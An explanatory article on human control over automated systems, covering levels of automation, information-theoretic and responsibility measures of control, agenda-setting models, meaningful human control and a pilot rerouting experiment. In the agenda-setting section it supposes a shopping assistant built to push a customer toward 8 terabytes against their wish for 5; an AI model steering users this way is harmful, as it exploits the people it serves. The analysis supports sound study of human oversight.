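# Human control when AI proposes the actions: choosing among options compared with continuous control

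## Selecting, approving and steering an automated system

Human control of an automated system is the power a person keeps over a machine that can do part of the job by itself. The person may steer the machine directly, so that it follows their hand movements, or the machine may suggest actions for the person to choose from, approve or object to. Engineers have compared these arrangements since the 1970s, first for undersea vehicles and aircraft, and later for robot arms and brain-computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into commands. The comparison now also matters for AI agents, programs that propose a step such as deleting a file or sending a payment and wait for someone to click "allow".

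### One cup, four arrangements

A person might use a joystick to make a robot arm fetch a cup from a table. The robot's hand moves in the direction they push, and moves faster when they push harder. They guide it around a milk jug, line it up with the cup and close its fingers.

A different robot has a camera and a planning program. Its screen highlights three grasps: by the handle, around the body, or from above by the rim. The person taps one and the arm carries it out. The robot could instead show only the handle grasp and wait for the person to approve it. Or it could show that grasp with a five-second countdown and reach for the handle at zero unless the person presses stop.

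All four versions can end with the same cup in the same hand. The work divides differently in each.

| Step | Joystick | Pick one of three grasps | Approve one grasp | Stop a scheduled grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the cup | Person | Person and machine | Person and machine | Machine; the person may be looking elsewhere |
| Generate options | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Choose | Person | Person, among three | Machine picks; person says yes or no | Machine, unless the person objects in time |
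| Execute | Person, moment by moment | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Correct | Person, at any point | Only if the designer added a way | By refusing beforehand; afterwards only if the designer added a way | By cancelling before the countdown ends; afterwards only if the designer added a way |

The joystick gives *continuous control*, also called proportional control, in which the system responds moment by moment and in proportion to the size of the person's input. Tapping one of three grasps is *option selection*, in which the machine generates the possible actions and the person picks one. The *option set* is the set of actions on the screen at one decision. Under *approval*, a proposed action runs only if the person agrees, while under a *veto* it runs unless the person stops it.

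Approval and veto can look nearly identical on a screen, with one proposed grasp and one button, but they differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Someone who has looked away or hasn't decided gets the cup only under a veto. A time limit doesn't determine which of the two a system uses. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) describes a tool for sorting documents into topics that proposes merging or splitting groups and gives the user some time to accept or decline. The tool acts when the user clicks accept, so this is approval even with a time limit.

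### The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank

Most later writing on the subject starts from a scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), drawn up for remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank thought nobody could yet build a robot able to do such work alone. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) explains that they wanted some of the benefits of automation without waiting for one. O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction* adds another motive: many people then believed a system was either automated or not, and the scale put steps in between. A *level of automation* is a position on such a scale, which runs from fully manual to fully automatic.

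The version in circulation is condensed. The list below paraphrases the one Inagaki (2003) gives in *Adaptive Automation*, which follows a 1992 work by Sheridan. The right-hand column adds the terms defined above.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The whole task |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions | A full option set |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | A short option set |
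| 4 | Suggests one action | Advice, which is an option set of one |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person agrees | Approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time to object, then acts | A veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | A report afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | A report on request |
| 9 | Acts, and determines whether to inform the person | Perhaps a report |
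| 10 | Decides everything and acts regardless of the person | Nothing |

Levels 4 and 5 are easy to confuse, but they differ in who carries out the action. Inagaki's example of level 4 is TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. When two aircraft are on course to collide, it gives the pilots a single instruction, such as to climb, and they have five seconds to begin. The system he described could not move the controls itself, and pilots could disregard an instruction they were certain was wrong. At level 5, the pilot would only have to agree to the climb, and the machine would then fly it.

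This makes the cup task hard to classify. Choosing among three grasps seems to be level 3, one level below TCAS, even though the arm does all the work once the person taps a grasp, while the pilot flies the aircraft by hand. The condensed list doesn't specify who carries out the action at levels 2 and 3, and a single number can't show that a person chose the movement and a machine performed it.

Some of the trouble comes from condensing the 1978 table, which ran to three pages, with one column for what the human does, another for what the computer does, and arrows between them. Johnson and colleagues list the elements from which Sheridan and Verplank built it: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the other party what happened. The paraphrases in circulation also disagree. In the Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems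 Integration* (2020), a workshop presentation, the computer at level 3 offers options and recommends one, so the recommendation appears next to the alternatives. In the condensed list, the computer has already dropped the alternatives when it suggests an action.

Descriptions of the lowest level also vary. In the condensed list, the person at level 1 makes every decision and takes every action, which would include steering with a joystick. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest levels of the 1978 scale as those where the person does everything up to the point where the computer carries out the decision. If that is right, the original scale would run from the person deciding and the machine executing to the machine doing both, and would not include continuous control.

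At level 6, in the wording that Johnson and colleagues adapt from the original, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". Later lists have only "a restricted time". A half-second countdown could satisfy the later wording, but it would be too short for anyone to use. Johnson and colleagues also note that the list of elements contains no "stop", although the level makes no sense without one.

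The scale is also limited in scope, which later users have often ignored. The title of the original table confined the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", but fetching a cup could be one such step or fifty. Picking "fetch cup" once gives a person almost no control over the path of the arm, while picking from a menu of small movements fifty times gives a lot, though both are option selection at the same level. Johnson and colleagues quote a later remark in which Sheridan expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the level descriptions.

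Their sharpest objection concerns the order of the levels. A machine that only compiles the list of options gets a low number because compiling seems a lesser task than selecting. They ask who holds the power when the machine filters that list and the person has no other way to know what was possible. The person who taps "by the rim" has chosen a grasp, but only from the three that the planning program had not ruled out.

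### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the scheme in 2000. They kept the levels but no longer assigned a single level to a whole system. They divided its functions into four classes, usually called stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer picks a level for each stage. For the robot arm, the stages are roughly capturing the camera image, estimating where the cup is and which way its handle points, choosing a grasp, and moving the arm.

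Inagaki's examples show how automation can affect a decision before anyone makes it. On some airliners, a fire bell will not ring during take-off until the aircraft has reached a set height, such as 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it has passed the take-off decision speed. This is automation of the first stage, and it deliberately delays an alarm to the crew. At the second stage, a terrain-warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map and shows the ground ahead in red, amber or green. The pilots still make every decision and every movement, but they base them on information that a machine has selected and interpreted.

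A system can also be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at the next. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. Its pilots had responded at once to a terrain warning but did not retract the speed brake they had deployed for the descent. Inagaki argues that automatically retracting the brake at full thrust could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting both at once. The machine would have taken over part of the execution to help the pilots do what they intended, so giving work to a machine does not always reduce human control.

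Rating each stage separately also clarifies cases that a single number obscures. In the interviews behind *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, a care worker described an acceptable robot as one that takes an order, responds, reports back, and gets the next order. The study matches this preference to level 1, no assistance. That level fits the decision stage, where the person would do all the work, but at the action stage the same robot would be close to fully automatic.

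The four stages have two gaps when applied to the cup, though. The third stage covers both generating options and choosing among them, so it doesn't easily distinguish the joystick user who thinks up a grasp from the screen user who taps one. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) separates these functions, with a taxonomy that allocates monitoring, generating options, selecting and implementing separately. The second gap is that correction has no stage of its own.

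### Who generates the options, and how finely the person can act

A menu differs from a joystick in where the possible actions come from, and in how often and in what increments the person can intervene. These two properties vary separately, but people who compare menus with joysticks often treat them as one.

Suppose the robot arm has buttons instead of the joystick, and each press moves the hand one centimetre left, right, up, down, forward or back. The input is as discrete as a menu choice, but this is still manual control because the person works out the whole route. Now suppose the planner has fixed the path to the cup, and the person uses a slider to set the speed along it. The slider is continuous and proportional, but it doesn't let the person change where the hand goes. The same can be true of a joystick if software guesses which object the person wants and supplies most of the movement.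 Engineers call that blend of human and machine commands *shared autonomy*.

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a household robot that users control with eye-tracking and EEG, electrical signals recorded from the scalp. Users give discrete commands in all three of its settings, but do less of the task as automation increases. In the most manual setting, they direct the robot's navigation with eye-tracking commands, select objects by eye and trigger each action by EEG. In the middle setting, they pick a landmark and the robot drives there unaided. In the most automatic setting, they pick a food or drink, and the robot does all the navigation and handling.

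*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines supervisory control as a person setting the initial conditions, monitoring, and occasionally adjusting, while a computer closes the control loop by measuring the result and correcting for it. Inagaki, following Sheridan, distinguishes *trading* control, where person and machine take turns at a function, from *sharing* control, where both work on the function at once. A lane-keeping system shares control with the driver, adding torque to the steering while the driver continues to steer. A flight crew trades control when it switches on the autopilot after the climb.

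People can use finer control only up to a point. According to the Aerospace Corporation's presentation, which adapts a list of Sheridan's, people can handle only control tasks with a bandwidth below one hertz, so they can't keep up with something that needs a fresh correction several times a second. Even if a computer reads a joystick a thousand times a second, the person holding it isn't making a thousand decisions in that time.

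When researchers replace a joystick with a menu in an experiment, they usually change both where the options come from and how fine the input is. If people then do better, or feel worse, the result alone can't show which change was responsible.

Shneiderman (2020) proposed another way of splitting the scale in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He called the ten levels "mind-limiting" because, on a single scale, every gain in automation counts as a loss of human control. He put automation and human control on separate axes and urged designers to aim high on both. The speed-brake proposal shows how that could work. But his second axis still treats human control as one quantity, although a veto with a long countdown lets a person prevent a grasp but not change it. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of medical robots, divides control further by proposing that hospitals report separately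 who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable.

### Four questions about control

The question of how much control the person has therefore needs to be split into smaller ones. Four questions cover most of it, and the same arrangement can do well on some and badly on others.

Influence is the extent to which the outcome depends on what the person does. With the joystick, the robot's hand can end up anywhere within reach. With three highlighted grasps, it can end up in one of three places, or stay where it is if the person picks none. Approval and veto both leave two outcomes, the proposed grasp or no grasp, and they give an attentive person exactly the same influence.

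Fit is whether the outcome matches what the person intended. If a robotic arm brings its owner the right cup at the right moment, unasked, the fit is perfect even though the owner had no influence. Someone with a tremor who controls the arm with a joystick has a large influence, but the fit is poor if they knock the cup over.

Correction covers what the person can still do once something has started to go wrong. A joystick user can change the arm's path as it moves. In the other three versions, the person can stop the arm only if someone built in a way to do so. Redirecting it partway, for example towards the rim because the handle turns out to be hot, requires a separate feature. How the person chose the grasp does not determine whether they can stop or redirect the arm.

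The last is the feeling of control, which psychologists study as the *sense of agency*, the experience of causing and controlling an action and its effects. This feeling can differ from the other three. The Aerospace Corporation warns in its list that an operator with a flexible interface may feel a false sense of empowerment. Suppose someone presses "approve", but a wiring fault means the button does nothing, and the arm fetches the cup on its own schedule a second later. If asked afterwards, they might well report that they had been in charge.

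## How to measure a person's control over the outcome

Researchers have proposed several measures of control, and these can produce very different scores for the same click. For example, a careless "approve" gets the maximum score on one measure and zero on another. Most of the measures concern influence, and one comes closer to measuring fit. None covers correction, and felt control requires separate questionnaires and experiments.

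### Counting a choice in bits

Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communications engineering, measures a choice by the uncertainty it removes. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, so doubling the number of options adds only one bit. A choice between two options carries 1 bit, a choice among four carries 2, and a choice among sixty-four carries 6.

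When some options are likelier than others, the choice carries less. The general formula is Shannon's entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability that the person picks each option, and the sum runs over all the options. If the person's choice is certain in advance, H is zero.

Suppose the robot arm shows four grasps and takes 30 seconds to carry out the chosen one. If all four are equally likely, the person supplies 2 bits every 30 seconds, or about 0.07 bits a second.

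For continuous control, the usual figures come from pointing at targets on a screen. Fitts's law predicts how long a person takes to reach a target of width W at distance D:

movement time = a + b log₂(1 + D/W)

The constants a and b depend on the person and the device. The logarithm is the difficulty of the movement in bits, and throughput is that difficulty divided by the time taken. A button 1 cm wide and 15 cm away has a difficulty of log₂ 16, or 4 bits, so someone who reaches it in 0.8 seconds has a throughput of 5 bits a second. *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing* (2026) gives the version that goes with the ISO 9241-9 standard, which replaces the drawn width of the target with an effective width, 4.133 times the standard deviation of where people land. Someone who hurries and scatters their clicks is credited with fewer bits for each movement.

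*Optimal Sensor Position for a Computer Mouse* (2020) reports mouse throughput of 4.0 to 7.0 bits a second, with a mean of 5.5, about 80 times the rate of the four-grasp menu. Joysticks usually score lower than mice, but not by enough to close this gap.

The factor of 80 is rough because the two kinds of bit aren't quite the same. *A Feedback Information-Theoretic Transmission Scheme (FITTS) for Modeling Trajectory Variability* (2018) describes Fitts's original law as a "vague analogy" with Shannon's formula for the capacity of a channel, and notes that researchers use competing definitions of throughput that behave differently. Throughput also ignores the route, so it doesn't measure how well someone steers a robot's hand around a milk jug. MacKenzie, Kauppinen and Silfverberg point out that it rests on a single measurement per trial, and they propose seven further measures of what happens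 along the way, such as how often the pointer leaves the target and re-enters it.

The larger problem is that capacity only limits how much a person could convey, whereas control depends on what happens as a result. At 5.5 bits a second, a mouse user could send 165 bits in the 30 seconds the menu user takes to send 2. But many of those bits might only correct the last second's overshoot, while the menu user's single tap may have settled the only thing they cared about, such as whether the arm grasps the handle or the rim. A program could also record all 165 bits and then move the arm along a path that doesn't depend on them.

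Bits don't measure stakes either. Choosing whether to keep or delete a backup counts as one bit, the same as choosing between two identical mugs. Moving the sensor inside the mouse to each user's best position raised average throughput from 5.80 to 6.03 bits a second, or about 4%. That helps users work faster but doesn't let them decide anything new. The same caution applies to the transfer rates that brain-computer interface researchers report in these units.

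### The share the machine leaves open

A better measure would count only the bits that reach the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed one, whose final version appeared in 2020. They call the quantity comparative causal responsibility and define it as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the whole system carries out. The Ys are the machine's part: the information it has acquired (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis of that information (Yₐ) and the action it selects (Yₛ). Together, the Ys and Z follow the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, with Z as the last stage. The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the Ys are known, and the denominator is the total uncertainty about the action. The result runs from 0, when the Ys completely determine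 the action, to 1, when the action is independent of them.

Suppose there are 64 possible actions, all equally common over many occasions, so that H(Z) is 6 bits. Each time, the machine shortlists four and the person picks one for reasons that don't appear in the machine's data. The machine contributes 4 bits by discarding 60 actions before the person looks. The person's contribution depends on how they use the list.

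| How the person picks | Bits from the person | Share of the 6 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly among the four | 2 | 33% |
| The top item 85% of the time, each other item 5% | 0.85 | 14% |
| Always the top item | 0 | 0% |

The user has the same screen and the same formal powers in all three rows. If a designer reports only that "the user chooses from four options", readers can't tell whether the user controls a third of the outcome or none of it.

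Douer and Meyer analyze a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. In one version the operator must approve the system's action, and in the other the operator can veto it. Both versions get the same score because the same information flows between machine and operator. But the model ignores time, so the score doesn't change if the operator has half a second to decide instead of an hour, or is away instead of watching.

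The operator's share depends heavily on how well the operator separates targets from non-targets compared with the automation. Douer and Meyer assume a rational operator who knows how good the automation is. If the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share falls below 20%, and at three times as sensitive it is close to zero. The share is larger if the operator and the designers weigh mistakes very differently, because a rational operator then relies less on the machine's advice, even when the machine is better at the task. With automation three times as sensitive, the share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% once the two thresholds for calling something a target differ by more than a factor of ten.

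#### Mistakes count as contribution

A person who departs from the machine's advice at random also adds uncertainty to the outcome, and the formula cannot distinguish that from judgement.

Suppose a machine proposes one action at a time, with each of the 64 equally likely, and one proposal in twenty is harmful in a way that the machine's data don't reveal. A careful reviewer who rejects exactly the harmful proposals scores about 5%. A reviewer who decides every proposal by coin toss scores 25%, five times the careful reviewer's share of the outcome, but lets half the harmful actions through.

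In a laboratory experiment reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) gave 60 students a simulated factory inspection task. Each student saw a rectangle, whose length was a clue to whether an item was defective, and a red or green light from a classification system, and then accepted or rejected the item. The researchers controlled how well a student could judge alone by changing how much the lengths of good and bad items overlapped. When the lengths overlapped more, a student judging alone could expect to be right about 69% of the time. The better of the two classification systems was right 87% of the time.

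A weak judge who made the best possible use of the better system would have had a 12% share of the decisions, but the students averaged 46%. Sensitivity measures the distance between the average good item and the average bad one, in standard deviations. It was 2.0 for the students working with the system and 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better to follow the light every time. A second experiment gave almost the same result, with a 43% share. In the other three pairings of judge and system from the first experiment, the average share came within 13 percentage points of the optimum, so the model predicts behaviour fairly well except where people overrate their own eyesight.

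The formula can also understate a person's control. Suppose someone always prefers the handle grasp and takes it whenever it is on the list. Anyone who knows this habit can predict the outcome from the list alone, so no uncertainty remains and the person's share is zero. Yet they chose what they wanted each time, and could have had the rim grasp if they had wanted it. Someone who chose on a whim would get a higher score, which is awkward in a measure of control.

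Part of the trouble is that the model assumes no noise inside the combined system, so anything the machine's variables don't explain counts as the person's contribution. In a real robot arm, a slipping gripper would raise the operator's score. Douer and Meyer also assume a stationary system, one whose probabilities stay fixed, so they suggest recalculating if the person is still learning. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a demonstration of the same model, describes its analysis as an initial step and leaves more complex automation to future work.

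Other measures assess a single event instead of averaging over many. Douer and Meyer describe a score due to Chockler and Halpern, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before a person's act would have made the difference. In a 3–0 vote, one other voter has to switch before any single vote matters, so each voter scores 1/2. If an action would not have happened without a person's click on "approve", that person scores 1, whether or not they read the proposal. Douer and Meyer's own formula gives the same person 0 if they approve everything, because it measures how much the person's clicking shapes outcomes in general, not whether this click mattered. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also uses a causal model of the decision, to judge how blameworthy an action is relative to an alternative action. Measuring a single event seems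 more natural when investigating an accident, but a designer choosing between two interfaces needs the average.

### What the person can reach when someone else makes the offer

Counting bits also leaves out who benefits from the options. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) introduced a simple model of this from political science. One party, the agenda setter, makes a proposal, and the voters can accept it or keep the status quo.

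Suppose a town will spend 2 million on its schools unless the voters approve a new budget. The deciding voter would like to spend 5 million, and the school board would like to spend 10 million. The voter minds overspending and underspending equally, so any budget between 2 and 8 million is at least as good for them as the status quo. The board knows this and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 8 million, which is as far from the voter's ideal as 2 million is. The voter accepts, and spending quadruples, but the voter is no better off than if the board had proposed nothing.

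If the voter can amend the offer, the result is 5.

The deciding voter could have vetoed any budget they disliked, but they couldn't get a budget of 5 because nobody proposed it. A veto protects a person from ending up worse off than under the status quo, though in this model the party that writes the proposal gets all the gains from changing it.

The proposer can therefore ask for more when refusal would leave the voter worse off. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) discusses the importance of the status quo in its opening part, and calls what happens if the answer is no the "reversion point". If refusal leaves the schools with 4 million, the board can get only 6 million. If it leaves them with nothing, the board can get the full 10 million, because the voter finds 10 million no worse than 0.

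The power to amend is limited because the proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model can also decline to make a proposal, which leaves the status quo in place. Suppose the town already spends 7 million. The board would prefer more, but the voter would reject anything above 7 million and would cut any amendable proposal to 5 million. So the board proposes nothing, and the voter's right to amend has no effect unless the voter can also introduce a proposal.

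All this comes from voting, so applying it to machines takes some care. A close match would be a shopping assistant run by a company that sells online storage. The customer has 2 terabytes and wants 5, but the company has designed the assistant to sell as close to 10 as it can, so it proposes 8. A longer menu may not help, because the assistant could offer 8, 9 and 12. Choosing among these three options conveys up to 1.6 bits, but the customer still does no better than 8.

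The example assumes that the proposer's aims differ from the person's and that the proposer knows exactly how much the person will tolerate. Both assumptions are often false. If the assistant aims at what the customer wants, it proposes 5, the customer agrees, and the right to amend adds nothing. A self-interested proposer that doesn't know the customer's limit may offer 9 and be refused, or offer 6 to avoid a refusal. People who could lose out this way therefore have a reason to keep their preferences private. A machine with a long record of what someone has approved is closer to the well-informed school board than a new machine is.

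The right to amend a proposal still has some value when the assistant shares the customer's aims but knows little about what they want. If the assistant guesses 6 terabytes, the customer will accept, since 6 is much better than 2, and will end up with one more terabyte than they wanted. If they could amend the proposal, they would change it to 5. The loss is smaller than with a self-interested proposer, and it shrinks as the assistant's guesses improve.

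The model also doesn't show how often proposers get the outcome they want in practice. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that, within a range of circumstances, someone can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but that nobody yet knew the limits of that range.

### Picking the best of several random options

A machine may produce varied options without favoring any outcome, as a planner might by starting its search from random points. How much does it help a person to choose among the options?

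Suppose a person ranked all the options the generator could produce from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) by their own preferences. A single random draw would have an average rank of 0.5. If the person sees N independent draws and picks the best, its average rank is N/(N + 1). This is because the chance that all N draws fall below a rank u is u to the power N. That chance averages 1/(N + 1) over all u from 0 to 1, and subtracting this from 1 gives the average rank of the best draw.

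| Options shown | Average rank of the best | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | |
| 2 | 67% | 17 points |
| 4 | 80% | 13 points |
| 8 | 89% | 9 points |
| 16 | 94% | 5 points |
| 32 | 97% | 3 points |

Going from one option to two gains almost as much as going from four to thirty-two, and the person has far less to read.

The same arithmetic applies to language models when a program draws n answers and keeps the one that scores highest, a method called best-of-n sampling. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that the kept answer beats a single fresh answer with probability n/(n + 1). Each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one wins with probability 1/(n + 1).

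The proof also shows how far picking the best of n options shifts the results from what the generator would produce by itself. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of this shift, is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. For the best of four, this is 0.92 bits, less than half of the 2 bits that a choice among four can carry. To get the full 2 bits, the chosen result would have to fall in the top quarter of the generator's range every time, spread evenly across it. With four random draws, there is a 32% chance that none falls in that quarter.

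Unlike the bit count, selection strength distinguishes careful picking from careless picking, so it measures fit as well as influence. Someone who picks at random among four options supplies the full 2 bits but gets an average rank of 50%, no better than having no choice, while someone who always recognises the best option gets 80%. The 80% figure assumes perfect judgement, so real people will fall somewhere between the two.

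The formula also assumes that the options are drawn independently. If a planner shows four nearly identical grasps by the handle, the person has little more than one option. A planner designed to vary its suggestions could give the person more control than the formula predicts.

However many options a person sees, they can't pick one that the generator never produces. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the generator has only two equally likely outputs. The standard formula for the shift keeps growing with the number of draws, but the true shift levels off at log 2, which is one bit. After a few draws the person almost always gets the better output, so more draws make almost no difference. Similarly, if a planner only ever proposes handle and body grasps, the person can't get a rim grasp by choosing among its proposals, though they could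 steer to one with a joystick.

Options that the planner rarely suggests are nearly as hard to reach. If it suggests the rim 1% of the time, a list of four independent suggestions includes the rim about 4% of the time, and a list of sixty-four about 47% of the time. A person also can't tell from a rank of 98% whether the generator's best option is good, since all of its options may be poor.

### Reasons and responsibility

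Philosophers have instead approached control by asking when it is fair to hold someone responsible. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) responds to the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many governments had agreed that humans should keep "meaningful" control but had not agreed on what that meant. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

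*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change to match if the reasons or facts were different. Their example is an image classifier that very successfully distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, but would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A robot arm that fetches the right cup only because it always fetches the leftmost one has the same defect.

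The person who always takes the handle grasp scored zero on the responsibility formula because their choices never varied. Under tracking, their control depends on whether the arm would have gone to the rim if they had a good reason to want the rim, and we can't determine that from past frequencies.

*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for its effects. This need not be the person at the controls. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the analogy of a drunk driver, who can't drive responsibly at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

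They also discuss a case that closely resembles option selection. A captain orders Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and will have all of them shot if Jim refuses. With sixteen prisoners, Jim's choice carries up to 4 bits, and it fully determines who dies. But the captain, whom they call the "choice architect", made the threat, and on the view they cite, he bears the responsibility.

So a person can supply many bits without having meaningful control. On this account, being present is not enough, and neither is contributing causally, as when someone presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. A system can also be under meaningful human control while nobody is choosing anything, provided that the people who designed and deployed it meet both conditions.

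The conditions are hard to apply, partly because they don't specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may track the reasons of designers or lawmakers instead of the operator's, and that it may serve bad ends while remaining under control. The storage assistant that persuades its customer to move up to 8 terabytes responds very well to the seller's reasons. Whether it meets the tracking condition depends on whether the customer's reasons are the ones that count. That is a moral judgement, and so is how much responsiveness is enough.

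Tracing can also fail when everyone involved means well. In one of their examples, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do because they lack training. Tracing fails here because no single person both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

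## What happens when the machine's options leave out a better one

When a machine's list leaves out the best action, the person can often still work out an action of their own. How much control they lose then depends on whether they look beyond the list and whether they choose the better action if they find it. The most detailed evidence comes from airline pilots planning routes around thunderstorms.

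### Three ways to reroute a flight

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a desktop tool for rerouting an aircraft in flight. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. One monitor showed a map with storms, winds and the navigation points that make up a route. The other listed each leg of the route, with fuel and arrival times. Pilots could switch between the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and could compare up to four routes on the screen.

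Ten pilots were randomly assigned to each of the tool's three versions. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points in sequence, and the computer worked out the altitudes, fuel and arrival time. The constraint version also let the pilot set the most turbulence and precipitation they would accept, and the computer then found the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version included both tools and displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began, using default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. Pilots in every group could draw their own routes, including those who were shown a suggestion.

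After about an hour and a half of training, each pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made the choice described.

| Case | Choice | Sketching | Constraint | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | Took the computer's exact route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | Missed the faster northern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
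| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | Took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | Took the northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In Case 1 a line of thunderstorms blocked the way, and all 30 pilots went north around it. Most of those who could get a route from the computer took the one it found, which passed close to the storm. Six of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes left more room. Layton and colleagues considered all these routes reasonable, so the computer's suggestion changed which routes pilots chose without making their choices clearly worse.

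In Case 2 the suggestion helped. The northern route around the storm had tailwinds and the southern route had headwinds, though the storm looked smaller on its southern side. Four sketchers went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers had never opened the wind map.

Layton and colleagues designed Case 3 so that the computer's suggestion would be bad. Storms covered a wide area, some with tops at 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The automatic version suggested an eastern route that ran between two severe storm cells, which could have grown and merged. The search program treated the forecast as certain, so it counted a forecast gap between storms as safe. A western route was better, but the program found it only if the pilot allowed light turbulence and precipitation.

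In their NASA report on these pilots, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The counts were four of ten pilots in the automatic group and one of ten sketchers. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for this difference. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 30% of the time if the design made no difference. The evidence from Case 1 is much stronger, with a reported probability below 0.4% that chance would produce such a difference. So the experiment shows clearly that a suggestion changes which route pilots choose, but it gives only weak evidence that a suggestion leads more of them to choose a dangerous one.

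Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on the results from both pilots and dispatchers in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. They concluded that a suggestion can significantly affect how people assess the situation and judge the alternatives if it arrives early in their own thinking. Because the result covers both professions, it is less likely to come from a habit peculiar to pilots. But both groups used the same tool, so the dispatchers' results don't show whether a different kind of flaw in the computer's planning would be easier to notice.

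### How an early suggestion affects the search

The recordings of pilots thinking aloud support a more specific explanation than too much trust in the computer. Layton and colleagues call labels such as "overreliance" too shallow to guide a designer.

The problem starts with the work that a suggestion makes unnecessary. In Case 1, pilots who sketched a route north eventually reached a navigation point where they had to choose between two legs. One stayed well clear of the storm, and the other turned back towards the destination, close to the forecast rain. They had to zoom in to choose, and the close-up showed how little room the second leg left. That led pilots to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

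Pilots who received a complete route never had to make that choice. Of the 20 pilots in the constraint and automatic groups, 18 looked at the computer's route on the national map and decided it was fine, often without displaying the navigation points. Only two of the 20 worked out more than one route in detail, compared with six of the ten sketchers. All the groups had access to the same data, but the sketchers had a reason to look at the relevant part.

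The researchers had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they didn't notice beforehand that the prediction applied to Case 1. They remark that, as designers, they had made the same oversight as the pilots.

A suggestion also affects how alternatives look, and this mattered more in Case 3. The computer had chosen the eastern route because the forecast showed no turbulence or precipitation along it, so a pilot who checked the route against the same forecast was bound to find it acceptable. The western route needed looser limits and therefore looked worse. Several pilots in the automatic group generated a western route, but rejected it solely because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They saw no other plausible route, so they returned to the computer's suggestion.

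The real problem with the eastern route was that the forecast might be wrong, which the check couldn't reveal. To see this, a pilot would have needed knowledge that wasn't on the display, such as how volatile summer thunderstorms in Texas are.

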